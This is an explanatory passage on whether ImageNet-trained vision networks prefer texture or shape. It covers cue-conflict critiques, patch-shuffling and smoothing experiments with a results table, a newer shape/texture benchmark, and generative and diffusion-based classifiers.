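Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that cue-conflict images favour texture over shape. Style transfer spreads the texture over both the object and the background, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does. It also carries over colours and pieces of outline from the texture's source. A chair texture can therefore contain recognisable parts of chairs, and the test counts a network that responds to those parts as preferring texture. In the original experiment, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

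Preferring a cue when cues conflict is also different from relying on it in normal pictures. To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues weakened one property at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the patches to disrupt the overall outline, or used a six-by-six grid to disrupt smaller parts too. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

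| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

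ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and relates each patch to all the others. CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with their captions, and its results are the closest to people's.

Disrupting local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy much more than smoothing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and have no built-in bias towards texture.

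The two treatments are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a six-by-six grid of patches leaves only 18% of the shape. Smoothing still reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth, compared with only 2% for people, and removing all the texture might have hurt the network much more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between patches. The team acknowledges that its methods can only reduce a property, not remove it. The results are strong evidence that local shape matters to these networks, and weaker evidence that texture matters little.

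The effect of modern training is easier to interpret, because the pictures are treated the same way in both rows. With the same architecture, newer training procedures more than doubled the accuracy the network kept when local shape was disrupted. They also made the network less dependent on texture, without any counterfactual images. Sauer and Geiger compared their method with an older kind of ResNet-50. It is still unknown whether CGN images would add anything to a network with modern training.

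The right cue also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Removing colour reduced performance the most on most of the medical datasets, and smoothing texture had a much larger effect on the aerial and satellite images than on ordinary photographs. From above, fields and residential areas look like patterns rather than objects with outlines, so a classifier that ignored texture would lose useful information.

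### A newer test of shape and texture

Kim, Lee and colleagues add that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise at all. The 88 participants in their experiments agreed fairly well about the shapes but poorly about the textures. Their agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet also had trouble, naming the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21% when they could choose among all their classes. When they could choose only among the test's classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, so the result depends heavily on which answers the test allows. A difference of this kind might explain why Ankit and colleagues got 48.1% for a network that scored 21.4% in the original paper,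 but neither paper gives enough detail to check.

Shape bias is also only a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A higher value can therefore mean that the network has become worse at textures instead of better at shapes. Sauer and Geiger don't report how many shapes and textures the CGN's shape head named correctly, so its shape bias of 54.8% may partly reflect a loss of the ability to recognise texture.

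The new test uses separate pictures for shape and texture. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as hourglasses, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberries, have a distinctive texture. Each picture shows only the distinctive cue. For each picture, the network ranks all its classes, and the score is 1 divided by the rank of the right one, so a right answer in second place scores 1/2 and one in hundredth place scores 1/100. The average score on the shape pictures is the network's sensitivity to shape, and the average on the texture pictures is its sensitivity to texture. Dividing either sensitivity by the sum of the two gives the network's preference for that cue.

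An ordinary ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49 on the new test, which is practically no preference, and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones were more sensitive to both shape and texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues also tested six larger models trained on much bigger collections of pictures. Three were versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and three were versions of DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels. All six had a statistically significant preference for shape on the new test, but two of the OpenCLIP versions had no clear preference on the cue-conflict images.

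These results need some caution. The test shows shape and texture in separate pictures, so it measures how well a network recognises each cue, not which one it relies on when they conflict. The shape and texture classes also differ, and some may be easier than others. The team judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected from various kinds of training. Despite their faults, cue-conflict images are closer to the situation that counterfactual training is meant to address.

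Spurious cues can still be harmful despite the finding that ordinary networks have no strong preference for texture, and these criticisms don't affect the background gap of 7.3 points. But the claim that networks prefer texture is a weaker reason for using the CGN on photographs than it seemed in 2021, and a higher shape bias is weaker evidence that the method has worked.

### Classifying with a generator

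A different approach uses the generator itself as the classifier. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a method that asks how probable the whole picture would be for each class, and chooses the class y with the highest value of

p(x | y) · p(y)

where x is the picture and p(y) is how common the class is. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once it has found one cue that predicts the label. A generator has to account for the entire picture, including the shape, which may make it less likely to settle on a shortcut. The paper reports better results than ordinary classifiers under realistic changes in the data, and the method does not require anyone to know which cue is spurious.

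*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes how a diffusion model can classify a picture. The program adds noise to the picture, removes the noise once for each class, and picks the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original.

This would not settle the ambiguity in Sauer and Geiger's digits. If a test picture shows a 4 in the colour of the 1s, a generator trained on colored MNIST has never produced that combination for either class. Class 4 accounts only for the strokes and class 1 only for the colour, so the prediction depends on how heavily the model weighs each mismatch. The approach has more information to use in photographs, where cues sometimes disagree.

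The main drawback of a diffusion classifier is the amount of computation it needs. An ordinary classifier needs one pass through the network per picture, while a diffusion classifier with 1,000 classes and, say, 50 noise levels for each would need 50,000. Huang and colleagues note that this makes even a full evaluation on ImageNet impractical. With the CGN, generating the images and training on them takes extra time once, but the finished classifier is about as fast as an ordinary ResNet-50.
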